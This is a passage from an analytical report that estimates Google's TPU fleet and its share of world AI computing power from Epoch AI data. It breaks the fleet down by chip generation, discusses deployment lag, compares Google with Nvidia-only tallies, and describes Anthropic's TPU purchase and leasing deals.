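| End of 2022 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.02 |
| End of 2023 | 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.28 |
| End of 2024 | 3.3 | 0.94 | 0.62–1.32 |
| 2 November 2025 | 5.7 | 3.10 | 2.2–4.1 |
| End of 2025 | about 6.0 | almost 4 | 3.1–4.5 |

The TPU counts start on 31 October 2022, when Broadcom's 2023 fiscal year began, so they also omit the v4 chips that Google received earlier in 2022.

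Epoch AI's January 2026 data stop at 2 November 2025, but Broadcom's revenue gives an estimate for the rest of the year. Google spent about $4.7 billion on TPUs in Broadcom's next fiscal quarter, and two-thirds of that is $3.1 billion. At median prices, an H100e costs about $4,400 as a Trillium and $5,100 as an Ironwood, so $3.1 billion buys 0.6–0.7 million H100e. Adding that to 3.10 million gives 3.7–3.8 million, which fits Epoch AI's "almost 4 million". The calculations below use 3.75 million.

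If 50–70% of the chips delivered in those two months were Ironwoods, Google received 320,000–390,000 chips in all, bringing the total to about 6 million.

The low and high ends of the ranges up to November 2025 are the sums of the low and high quarterly estimates. These ranges are too wide, because an overestimate in one quarter can offset an underestimate in another. If all the errors were independent, the November 2025 range would shrink to about 2.8–3.4 million, or 9% either side. Epoch AI's interval for the end of 2025 is wider, at nearly 20% either side, which makes sense because some errors affect every quarter in the same direction. For example, if Broadcom's margin on TPUs has always been lower than Epoch AI assumes, all the chip counts are too low.

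The fleet's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, mostly because the chips got faster. Google received about 2.7 million TPUs that year, only a quarter more than in 2024, but they added almost four times as much computing power as the 2024 deliveries. The average TPU delivered in 2025 was worth about 1.0 H100e, up from 0.33 in 2024.

### The fleet by generation

The next table breaks down the total for 2 November 2025. The first row includes about 30,000 v4i chips, a version of the v4 that Google used only for running finished models.

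| Generation | Chips (thousands) | Share of chips | H100e (thousands) | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 and v4i | 293 | 5% | 39 | 1% |
| v5e | 2,358 | 42% | 468 | 15% |
| v5p | 665 | 12% | 308 | 10% |
| v6e (Trillium) | 2,264 | 40% | 2,100 | 68% |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 80 | 1% | 187 | 6% |
| Total | 5,660 | | 3,103 | |

The v5e and the Trillium each made up about two-fifths of the chips, but the Trilliums had more than four times as much computing power. The total in H100e therefore depends mainly on the Trillium count. If Epoch AI's Trillium estimate is 20% too high, the total is about 11% lower than the table shows. The same error in the v5e count would change the total by only 3%.

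These figures also allow a check on chip counts for 2025. The fleet gained about 2.8 million H100e that year, so dividing by the number of chips gives the average power per chip, and the average shows how many must have been Ironwoods. Suppose Google had received only 2 million TPUs. The average would be 1.4 H100e, and if all the chips were Trilliums or Ironwoods, the Ironwood share *x* would have to satisfy:

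0.93 × (1 − *x*) + 2.33 × *x* = 1.4

A count of 2 million chips for 2025 is incompatible with a gain of 2.8 million H100e. To produce that gain, about a third of the chips, or 670,000, would have to be Ironwoods. The true number would be slightly higher, because some of the chips delivered early in 2025 were slower v5e and v5p models. But Epoch AI counts only 80,000 Ironwoods by early November, and estimates that Broadcom shipped 310,000 in the whole first quarter of 2026.

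The outside estimates for 2025 fit better. By the same formula, Ironwoods would have to make up about 17% of Mizuho's 2.4 million chips and about 3% of GF Securities' 2.9 million. With 2.7 million chips, the share is about 8%, or 11% after allowing for the v5 chips. An 11% share is nearly 300,000 Ironwoods for the year, most of them delivered in November and December.

### An earlier estimate, from 2024

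Epoch AI made its first widely quoted estimate in October 2024, before it had built its revenue model for TPUs. *The Decoder*'s "Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power" reported that Google had at least 600,000 H100e in TPUs, which probably already gave it more AI computing power than any other company.

For that estimate, Epoch AI relied on TechInsights, which had estimated TPU production from the revenue of Broadcom and memory suppliers, and SemiAnalysis, which had reported that Google was running "millions" of TPUs in data centres that drew over a gigawatt. Epoch AI assumed that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the v4, and calculated that a gigawatt of TPUs would match the computing power of about 650,000 H100s. A gigawatt would power about 2.3 million v4 chips at about 430 watts each.

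The 2024 estimate used 16-bit speeds, so it isn't directly comparable with the later totals. The choice of 8-bit or 16-bit speeds matters only for the oldest chips, since the v5e, v5p and Trillium have the same H100e value either way if the v5p gets its higher 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's newer data give a total of 650,000 H100e for the end of September 2024 using 8-bit speeds. Using 16-bit speeds doubles the value of the v4 and v4i and raises the total to 690,000. Both figures are close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 650,000.

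This agreement is useful because the newer data come from Broadcom's revenue, while the 650,000 came from electricity use. Converting the newer chip counts into power gives a second comparison. The 2.7 million TPUs delivered by September 2024 had a combined maximum power rating of about 770 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) multiplies TPU ratings by 1.74 to include the rest of the server, but takes that factor from an Nvidia rack. Google's figure of nearly 10 megawatts for an Ironwood pod implies a factor of only about 1.13. With these two factors, the fleet would have needed 0.9–1.3 gigawatts, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's "over a gigawatt".

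The comparison isn't exact. Google had probably not installed all the chips delivered by September, which lowers the expected power use, but it was also running TPUs from before November 2022, which the newer data leave out.

### H100e mistaken for chips

Press reports have said Google owned 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs (the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). These figures appear to be in H100e, because they add up to 5.1 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 million H100e for Google's total at the end of 2025, and the TPU figure matches "almost 4 million".

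Google had received about 6 million TPUs, which is more than the H100e figure because the average TPU in its fleet was less powerful than an H100. Its GPUs were more powerful than an H100 on average, so it had fewer than 1.3 million GPUs. Nvidia's recent sales outside China averaged about 1.6 H100e per chip, based on Epoch AI's counts of 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Google bought a similar mix, it had about 0.8 million GPUs.

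The mistake also distorts any calculation based on the number of chips. Multiplying 3.8 million TPUs by $12,000, the price of an Ironwood, gives about $46 billion, while Epoch AI's prices and counts imply that Google spent roughly $25 billion on TPUs between late 2022 and the end of 2025.

The 2024 estimate was also misreported. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, ranked companies by H100e but described Microsoft's 660,000 H100e as "660,000 AI chips". It also gave Google 1.24 million H100e, "including 320,000 custom TPUs", which can't be right if TPUs alone supplied at least 600,000 H100e. The 320,000 probably refers to Google's Nvidia chips. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s by mid-2024, and Epoch AI puts Google's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at around 8%, which would give Google the equivalent of about 240,000.

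### Shipments in 2026

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates Broadcom's shipments for the third calendar quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e. The growth it reports implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000 chips, or 1 million H100e. The table compares 2026 with the same quarters of 2025.

| Quarter | Chips, 2025 | Chips, 2026 | H100e, 2025 (millions) | H100e, 2026 (millions) |
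|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 597,000 | 441,000 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Q2 | 691,000 | about 485,000 | 0.63 | about 1.0 |
| Q3 | 781,000 | about 800,000 | 0.80 | about 2.0 |
| Total | 2.07 million | 1.73 million | 1.86 | about 3.8 |

Broadcom shipped fewer TPUs in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, but together they provided twice the computing power. In the third quarter alone, almost the same number of chips as a year earlier provided 2.5 times the computing power. Epoch AI estimates the same yearly growth rate for the computing power of all AI chips sold since 2024.

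Broadcom shipped as much TPU computing power in nine months as it had in the previous three years. By the end of September 2026, the running total was 7.7 million chips, with computing power of about 7.6 million H100e.

Google doesn't own all of that, since the 2026 figures appear to include the Ironwoods that Broadcom delivered to Anthropic. Each 10% of the year's shipments that went to Anthropic would lower Google's total by about 0.4 million H100e. If Anthropic received a quarter, for example, Google owned about 6.6 million H100e of TPUs by the end of September.

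The price of an Ironwood could matter even more. At $8,000 per chip instead of $12,000, Broadcom's shipments for the first three quarters would be about 5.6 million H100e rather than 3.8 million. An error in this price would have had little effect in earlier years because Broadcom was selling few Ironwoods, but it now affects most of each quarter's estimate.

### Retired chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this hardly affects its estimate because the fleet has grown so quickly. All the TPUs delivered before 2024 add up to 0.21 million H100e, or 6% of the total at the end of 2025. Even if Google had scrapped every one of them, the corrected total would still be well within Epoch AI's interval.

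Retirements would affect the number of chips more than total computing power. TPUs from before 2024 made up 19% of all TPUs delivered by the end of 2025, because they were mostly slow, cheap v5e chips. Estimating the number of chips in use therefore requires knowing how long Google keeps them.

Epoch AI suggests that Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years. If Google retired every TPU after three years, it would lose 0.01 million H100e from this series by the end of 2025 and 0.21 million by the end of 2026. The loss would reach 0.94 million by the end of 2027, an eighth of what Broadcom had shipped by September 2026. Google says that TPUs seven and eight years old are still fully used, so the real losses are probably smaller.

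### Chips waiting to be switched on

Deployment lag has a much bigger effect than retirement, because the newest chips provide most of the computing power. An analyst can allow for the lag by counting only the chips sold by an earlier date. With a one-quarter lag, for instance, the TPUs running at the end of December 2025 are those sold by the end of September.

Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, most likely about one quarter, when it estimates how much Nvidia hardware OpenAI was using. The table uses the same range for Google's TPUs.

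| Lag between sale and use | TPUs running at end of 2025 (millions of H100e) | Share of TPUs owned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 100% |
| Half a quarter | 3.2 | 87% |
| One quarter | 2.8 | 75% |
| Four months | 2.5 | 68% |
| Two quarters | 2.0 | 53% |

With a three-month lag, a quarter of the TPU computing power was not yet running. Epoch AI assumes the same lag but also counts Nvidia chips, and estimates that about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running. If the lag was four months and Google's Nvidia chips followed the same pattern as its TPUs, only about 3.4 million were running. Under that assumption, lengthening the lag from three months to four lowers the running total by more than 0.3 million H100e.

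No public evidence shows how long the lag is for TPUs. Google designs its own servers and data centres, which could make installation quicker than for a company renting Nvidia chips through a cloud provider. But the shortages of power and land that Google has mentioned could slow it down.

The share waiting depends on growth as well as on the lag. If a fleet grows by a factor of *g* each year and chips take *L* years to enter service, the share running is:

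share running = *g*^(−*L*)

A three-month lag in installing chips leaves 71% of them running if the fleet quadruples in a year, and 84% if it doubles. A company can therefore have many idle chips because it is buying so many, even if it isn't slow to install them.

A lag between delivery and use also changes the mix of chips running. Google had received nearly 300,000 Ironwoods by the end of 2025, but with a one-quarter lag only about 51,000 would have been in use, enough for five or six full pods, and Trilliums would have supplied most of the computing power.

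### What H100e leaves out

Measuring chips at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the v4's computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom sold about 119,000 v4s in the first quarter of 2023. At 8 bits, each counts as 275 ÷ 1,979 = 0.139 H100e, or 16,500 in total. At 16 bits, each counts as 275 ÷ 989 = 0.278 H100e, or 33,100 in total. Using 16-bit speeds would add only about 1% to the whole fleet's November 2025 total.

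The choice between the v5p's two published 8-bit speeds matters more. Epoch AI uses the higher speed. Using the lower one would reduce the fleet's estimated computing power by 13% for the end of 2024 and by 5% for November 2025.

Memory is a bigger omission. A chip has to hold a model's parameters in memory, and it spends much of its time reading them when it generates text. According to TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, an Ironwood has six times the memory of a Trillium and can read it 4.5 times as fast. Measured in H100e, though, an Ironwood counts as only 2.5 Trilliums.

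The TPUs delivered by November 2025 had the computing power of about 3.1 million H100s but the memory of only about 2.5 million, a fifth fewer. Their memory totaled about 197 million gigabytes, compared with 80 GB per H100. Trilliums had 68% of the fleet's computing power but 37% of its memory, while the v5p had 10% of the computing power and 32% of the memory. H100e therefore understates the value of Google's older training chips, at least for work that needs a lot of memory.

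The unit also doesn't reflect how the chips are connected. Trillium pods hold only 256 chips, and in November 2025 the generations with pods of thousands (v4, v5p and Ironwood) made up only about 17% of the fleet's computing power. Google can spread a job across many small pods, but data then has to travel between them over a slower network. Compared with what its total computing power might suggest, the fleet was better suited to running models for many users at once and less suited to a single enormous training run.

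Actual speed can also differ from peak speed. If TPUs reached 90% of their rated peak in training and H100s reached 80%, the 3.1 million H100e would do the work of about 3.5 million H100s. These percentages are illustrative, and the advantage could vary between TPU generations and between AI models.

H100e may also understate how quickly capacity is growing for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for this work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. The estimate covers AI chips in general, so it doesn't show how much Google's capacity grew. But the switch from Trillium to Ironwood increased memory much more than arithmetic speed, so a similar gap is likely for TPUs.

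## Google's share of world AI compute, and why Nvidia-based tallies understate it

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was about 25% of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the main AI chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e in all. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI, not counting smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's figures imply that Google's share was about 20% a year earlier. The share rose because the computing power of Google's TPUs grew fourfold in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled.

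### What the world total includes

The table breaks down the 20 million by chip designer, using Epoch AI's estimates. The rows add up to slightly less than the total, partly because the AMD figure runs only to September 2025.

| Chip designer | H100e sold by end of 2025 (millions) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 13 | about 65% |
| Google (TPU) | 3.8 | 19% |
| AMD | about 1.0 | 5% |
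| Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia) | about 1.0 | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | 0.2% |

Epoch AI added Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, after the others. Cambricon sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025, each with roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so including it barely changes Google's share.

The total leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use, as well as those sold by Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they made up the full 10%, the world total would be about 22 million H100e and Google's share would fall to 22–23%. The true effect is probably smaller. Meta, for instance, has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's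 speed.

The data also omit older chips and consumer graphics cards. Coverage begins in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for TPUs and 2024 for the other large designers. Sales have grown so fast that earlier chips would add little to the total. Gaming cards can run small AI models, but data-centre products bring in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue, and large AI companies rarely use anything else.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved Nvidia chips totaling 0.3–1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The world total already includes these chips because Nvidia had sold them to someone. Counting them as China's raises its share and lowers that of smaller owners elsewhere, but leaves Google's at 25%.

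Combining figures from different dates can badly distort Google's percentage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of "more than 15 million" H100e, based on data that stopped before the end of 2025. Dividing Google's later figure of 5 million H100e by that total would give 33%. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its ownership data, which had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and overstated the total by about a million H100e. The correction raised Google's share by about one percentage point.

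No comparable ownership total exists yet for 2026. Epoch AI left the first quarter out of its analysis of the largest owners because the data weren't final, and the estimates of AI developers' computing power it released in September 2026 also stop at December 2025.

Growth rates suggest that TPUs have roughly kept their share of the world's computing power since then. The total computing power of all TPUs delivered rose 2.7 times, from about 2.8 million H100e in September 2025 to 7.6 million a year later. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's 8-bit computing power was growing 2.6 times a year. Google's own share has probably slipped a little because Anthropic now buys some TPUs.

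### Google's place in an Nvidia-only count

Counting only Nvidia chips makes Google's AI compute look much smaller than it is. The next table shows the difference for the five hyperscalers. It multiplies each company's estimated share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue by the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold, then adds the company's other AI chips: TPUs for Google, Trainium and Inferentia for Amazon, and AMD chips for the other three.

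| Company | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Nvidia chips (millions of H100e) | Other AI chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Meta | 13% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Google | 9% | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Amazon | 9% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Oracle | 7–8% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

An Nvidia-only count includes about 90% of Microsoft's computing power and 80% of Meta's, but only a quarter of Google's. By that count, Google is level with Amazon and behind Microsoft and Meta. With other chips included, Google ranks first, with about two-thirds more computing power than Microsoft.

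The shortcut gives slightly low totals. Epoch AI puts Meta's holdings at 2.3 million H100e, for example, and finds that the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 67% in the table. Part of the gap comes from the discounts that large buyers get, which the table ignores. Meta and Amazon are too close to rank this way, but Google's lead is much larger than these discrepancies.

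### What the Nvidia tallies measure

Omdia, a market-research firm, produced one of the most widely quoted comparisons. It estimated in late 2024 how many Nvidia AI chips each large company had bought that year:

- Microsoft: 485,000
- Meta: 224,000
- Amazon: 196,000
- Google: 169,000
- Oracle: 125,000

Omdia's figures cover only one year's purchases of Nvidia chips, so they don't show which company had the most AI computing power, or which added the most that year. Epoch AI estimates that Google also received TPUs totaling about 730,000 H100e in 2024. If each Nvidia chip counts as one H100e, Google added about 900,000 H100e in TPUs and Nvidia chips combined, nearly twice what Microsoft added in Nvidia chips.

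Omdia's counts may also be too low. Epoch AI's own estimate of Nvidia's 2024 sales is significantly higher, perhaps because Omdia's figures covered only part of the year. The ratios between companies are therefore more useful than the counts. Applying Epoch AI's revenue shares to its higher sales estimate gives Microsoft about 700,000 H100e of Nvidia chips for 2024 and Google about 270,000. With TPUs included, Google's total is about a million H100e, still more than Microsoft's.

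In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, 5.6%. The estimates were meant to show Nvidia's investors how heavily the company depends on a few customers. They cover all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming. Data-centre products made up about 88% of the total, so Alphabet's share of data-centre revenue was about 6.4%. Google already had about 20% of the world's AI computing power at the time, so using 5.6% as its share would understate it by a factor of three or more.

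Nvidia's regulatory filings are even easier to misread because they give the percentage of revenue from its largest customers without naming them. Epoch AI points out that these customers are generally direct buyers, which include companies that assemble servers for someone else, so they may not be Microsoft, Meta or Google.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) includes two kinds of count, one of which tracks the chips researchers mention in AI papers. Nvidia accounts for about 91% of the mentions projected for 2026. Mentions of TPUs are down 7% from the previous year, even though TPU computing power more than doubled over roughly the same period. Google's largest models run on TPUs, but large AI companies publish less of their best work, and papers that use a model through a cloud service often don't specify its hardware. Air Street Press warns that citations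 are a poor measure of private use.

The other count adds up Nvidia chips in publicly known clusters. By July 2026 it included about 461,000 deployed Hopper chips (the H100 and its close relatives) and about 120,000 from the newer Blackwell generation. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is around a tenth of the Hoppers and a twentieth of the Blackwells that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025.

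The index's coverage also favours owners with a few very large, well-publicised sites. The 200,000 chips at xAI's Colossus 1 are 43% of the Hoppers in the index, although xAI owned only about 4% of total Nvidia computing power at the end of 2025. Air Street Press names the six largest Hopper deployments, none of them Google's, and says it won't invent counts for cloud companies that don't disclose them. The index is useful for following particular construction projects, but a ranking of owners based on it would miss most of Google's Nvidia chips and all its TPUs.

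### Estimating Google's Nvidia purchases

Google doesn't report how much it spends with Nvidia, so Epoch AI combines two kinds of evidence. Nvidia regularly says what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers as a group, and outside analysts estimate how much each company buys.

Google accounted for about 7% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or 8% of its data-centre revenue, according to the average of the analysts' estimates. No equally detailed estimates cover 2025, so Epoch AI adjusts the 2024 shares to fit Nvidia's later statements. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The 2024 shares for the first three add up to 37%, and Oracle probably bought 7–8%, which leaves about five percentage points unexplained. Epoch AI assigns part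 of this gap to Google and Amazon, bringing each to about 9%.

The group of buyers that Nvidia describes can change from quarter to quarter. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia again reported the group's share as about half, but the group now included Meta. With Meta included, the earlier figure would have been around 60%. The largest buyers' share therefore fell even though the reported figure stayed about the same, and Epoch AI lowers its estimate for each of them that quarter.

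The next step converts revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do, so a dollar buys them more chips than average. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* at 10%, the result is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. With a 5% discount, it is 1.03. Google's 9% of revenue therefore corresponds to about 9.4% of the chips, which raises the estimate of its Nvidia holdings from 1.17 million H100e to about 1.22 million.

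Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for 2025, partly because The Information reported in January 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. $10 billion alone would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year, although buyers cancelled or delayed some of the orders.

A share as high as 15% is also unlikely, because it would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta, whose capital spending was rising quickly. Google's capital spending exceeded Meta's by about $18 billion in 2025, but Google probably spent more than that on TPUs and the servers and buildings that house them, so it could easily have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did.

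The estimate of Google's Nvidia holdings is modest, but it noticeably affects Google's share of world AI compute. If Google accounted for 5% of Nvidia's sales, it would own 0.65 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 22% of the world total. At 15%, it would own 1.95 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 29% of the total.

Google keeps buying Nvidia chips largely because its cloud customers want them. Nvidia chips are still the most popular choice among companies that rent AI computing power, and customers who have written software for them may not want to adapt it for TPUs. If Google stopped offering Nvidia chips, it could lose those customers to Amazon or Microsoft. Google also buys them because TPUs are in short supply.

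### Whether the lead survives errors

TPUs count towards both Google's total and the world's, so an error in the TPU estimate changes both. The two ends of its 90% interval give these shares:

- At 3.1 million, Google would own 4.3 of 19.3 million H100e, or 22%.
- At 4.5 million, it would own 5.7 of 20.7 million, or 28%.

Google is well ahead of Microsoft's 3.0 million H100e in both cases. If the Nvidia estimates are right, Microsoft would match Google only if Epoch AI had overestimated TPU computing power by a factor of two. Epoch AI raised its TPU estimate by 36% in January 2026, and undoing that increase would leave Google with about 4 million H100e, still a third more than Microsoft.

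A harsher test is to assume several errors at once. In its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI allowed that Microsoft might account for as much as 25% of Nvidia's revenue. If Microsoft's share is 25%, Google's is only 5%, and the TPU total is at the bottom of its interval, Google would own about 3.75 million H100e and Microsoft about 3.5 million. Microsoft would move ahead only if Nvidia had also sold roughly 10% more computing power than Epoch AI estimates. That is possible, but it would require four separate errors in the same direction.

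Google's lead was much less secure a year earlier. At the end of 2024, Google had about 1.3 million H100e and Microsoft had about 1.1 million, including AMD chips. If Google's TPU total were at the low end of the range for that date, 0.62 million, Google would have been behind Microsoft.

Comparing two published intervals is a poor substitute for this kind of test, because the same error can affect both companies' estimates. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of two companies with overlapping intervals for their Nvidia holdings, both of which include uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. Suppose Nvidia sold between 11 and 15 million H100e, and one company bought 21% and another 17%. The first would own 2.3–3.2 million H100e and the second 1.9–2.6 million. The ranges overlap, but the first company owns more whatever Nvidia's total is.

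Errors in the buyers' estimated shares can offset each other. Nvidia's statements limit the large buyers' combined purchases, so their Nvidia holdings can't all be at the top of their intervals. If Microsoft bought more than estimated, one of the others probably bought less.

Unlike Microsoft and Meta, Google gets most of its computing power from TPUs. A mistake about Broadcom's profit margin would therefore change Google's total but not Microsoft's, while a mistake about Nvidia's prices would affect Microsoft's total much more than Google's. If Google's interval overlapped Microsoft's, that would be a better reason to doubt their ranking than an overlap between Microsoft's and Meta's.

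### The share by other measures

Google's percentage also depends on what is compared. The next table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 data, which covers Nvidia and TPU sales until around the start of November 2025. It replaces the original estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips with the 1.4 million Amazon later disclosed, and assumes Google bought 9% of the Nvidia chips not designed for China.

| Measure | All tracked chips | TPUs | Google's Nvidia chips | Google's share |
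|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 19.6 million | 5.7 million | 0.7 million | 32% |
| Computing power (H100e) | 17.3 million | 3.1 million | 1.0 million | 24% |
| Maximum chip power | 11.3 GW | 1.9 GW | 0.6 GW | 22% |
| Purchase price | $300bn | $21bn | $20bn | 14% |

Google has the largest share by number of chips because many of its TPUs are small. Its 5.1 million is about a quarter of the world total, which is about 20 million whether counted in chips or H100e. Readers therefore can't tell from the percentage when a press report confuses the two units, as Ben's Bites' *Epoch AI* does.

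Google's share of chip power is close to its share of computing power because TPUs and Nvidia chips are about equally efficient. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt supports about 1,010 H100e of TPUs or 945 H100e of Nvidia chips once the rest of each server is included. If TPU servers have less overhead than Nvidia's, as Google's power figure for Ironwood pods suggests, Google's share of the electricity that AI chips use would be lower than its share of computing power.

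Google's share is by far the lowest when measured by spending. In these data, Google paid about $6,900 per H100e for its TPUs, while Nvidia's customers outside China paid about $19,800. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's higher profit margin, since an Ironwood and a B200 cost similar amounts per H100e to make. If Google had paid Nvidia's prices per H100e, its share of spending would have been about 24%, matching its share of computing power.

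The TPU price covers only what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, so it leaves out Google's own design work. Even so, ranking companies by spending underrates Google. Epoch AI places Google third in capital spending in 2025, behind Amazon and Microsoft, although Google owned the most AI computing power.

Counting only running chips changes Google's share less, provided the same deployment lag applies to everyone. With a one-quarter lag, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, around 4 million of them Google's, which is again 25%. With a two-quarter lag, the world total falls to about 12 million, and Google would have had about 2.0 million H100e of TPUs and 0.75 million of Nvidia chips running, or 23%. Its share falls slightly because its fleet was growing faster than the world's, so a larger fraction of its chips were too new to be running.

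The gap is larger if Google installs chips more slowly than other companies do. If Google's lag is four months and everyone else's is three, Google would have about 3.4 million of the 16 million H100e running, or 21%. Google would still have more H100e running than Microsoft owned in total. But without evidence that Google is slower, assuming a longer lag for it could understate its share.

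## TPU sales and rentals to Anthropic and other companies

When other companies rent TPUs from Google Cloud, the chips stay in Google's fleet. Chips they buy from Broadcom never enter it. Google also sells complete TPU systems, and those chips leave its fleet when it delivers them.

Until 2025 outside companies could only rent, so analysts could credit every TPU to Google. That stopped working in 2026, mainly because of Anthropic.

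### Anthropic's agreements

In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would get access to up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity expected to come online in 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars. TPUs supply only part of Anthropic's computing power, since it also uses Nvidia's chips and Amazon's Trainium, and it described Amazon as its primary training partner.

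Broadcom told investors in September 2025 about a $10 billion order from an unnamed customer. In December it identified the customer as Anthropic and disclosed a further $11 billion order, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025).

The next agreement was much larger. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed a deal with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes a regulatory filing in which Broadcom gave its share as about 3.5 gigawatts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the total from Google and Broadcom at five gigawatts. If both figures are right, the other 1.5 gigawatts would presumably come through Google.

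By September, Broadcom expected Anthropic to need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). These figures probably include the 3.5 gigawatts from April, so adding that amount to them would count some chips twice.

Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing includes commitments of $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An amended version lists a commitment to Google of at least $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes that money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as Google delivers it. Anthropic didn't disclose how much of the Google Cloud spending is for TPUs.

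Parekh estimates that about half of Anthropic's compute commitments involve TPUs. This estimate includes $125–150 billion that Anthropic only expects it could spend on them from 2028 to 2031. Without that amount, the Broadcom leases and the Google commitment come to about $280 billion, roughly a third of the $895.4 billion total for all suppliers given in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

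### How many chips Anthropic buys and how many it rents

The October announcement didn't separate purchases from rentals. In Patel and colleagues' split, Anthropic would buy 400,000 chips, which they match to the $10 billion order, and rent the other 600,000 under a contract they value at $42 billion. That contract would account for most of the $49 billion increase in Google Cloud's backlog of signed business that quarter.

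The rental works out to $70,000 per chip, compared with $25,000 for the purchase. The rental price is higher because it also covers several years of data-centre space, electricity and maintenance. Dividing the value of a cloud contract by the purchase price of a TPU would therefore greatly overstate the number of chips.

The split predates the disclosure of the $11 billion order. At $25,000 each, that order would buy another 440,000 chips, bringing the total from Broadcom to 840,000. With the 600,000 rented chips, Anthropic would have over 1.4 million, well above the one million Google announced. Either the second order went beyond the October agreement or Anthropic decided to rent fewer chips and buy more. Neither company has published a revised split.

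### Who owns the chips Anthropic doesn't rent from Google

Anthropic leases many of the chips it gets through Broadcom, so "bought" describes them only loosely. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform, a company set up to borrow money, buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo have committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of these systems, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans.

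Anthropic's accounts also show that it owns few chips. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Even if Anthropic had spent all of that on Ironwoods at $12,000 each, it would have bought only about 40,000.

Broadcom also has a financial interest in the leased chips because it supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can either step in as the tenant or have the racks sold. Those who lent the remaining $4.5 billion have no such support, so they depend more on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt.

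Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). The loans carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic can therefore use chips well before it pays for them, so its cash payments don't reliably indicate deliveries.

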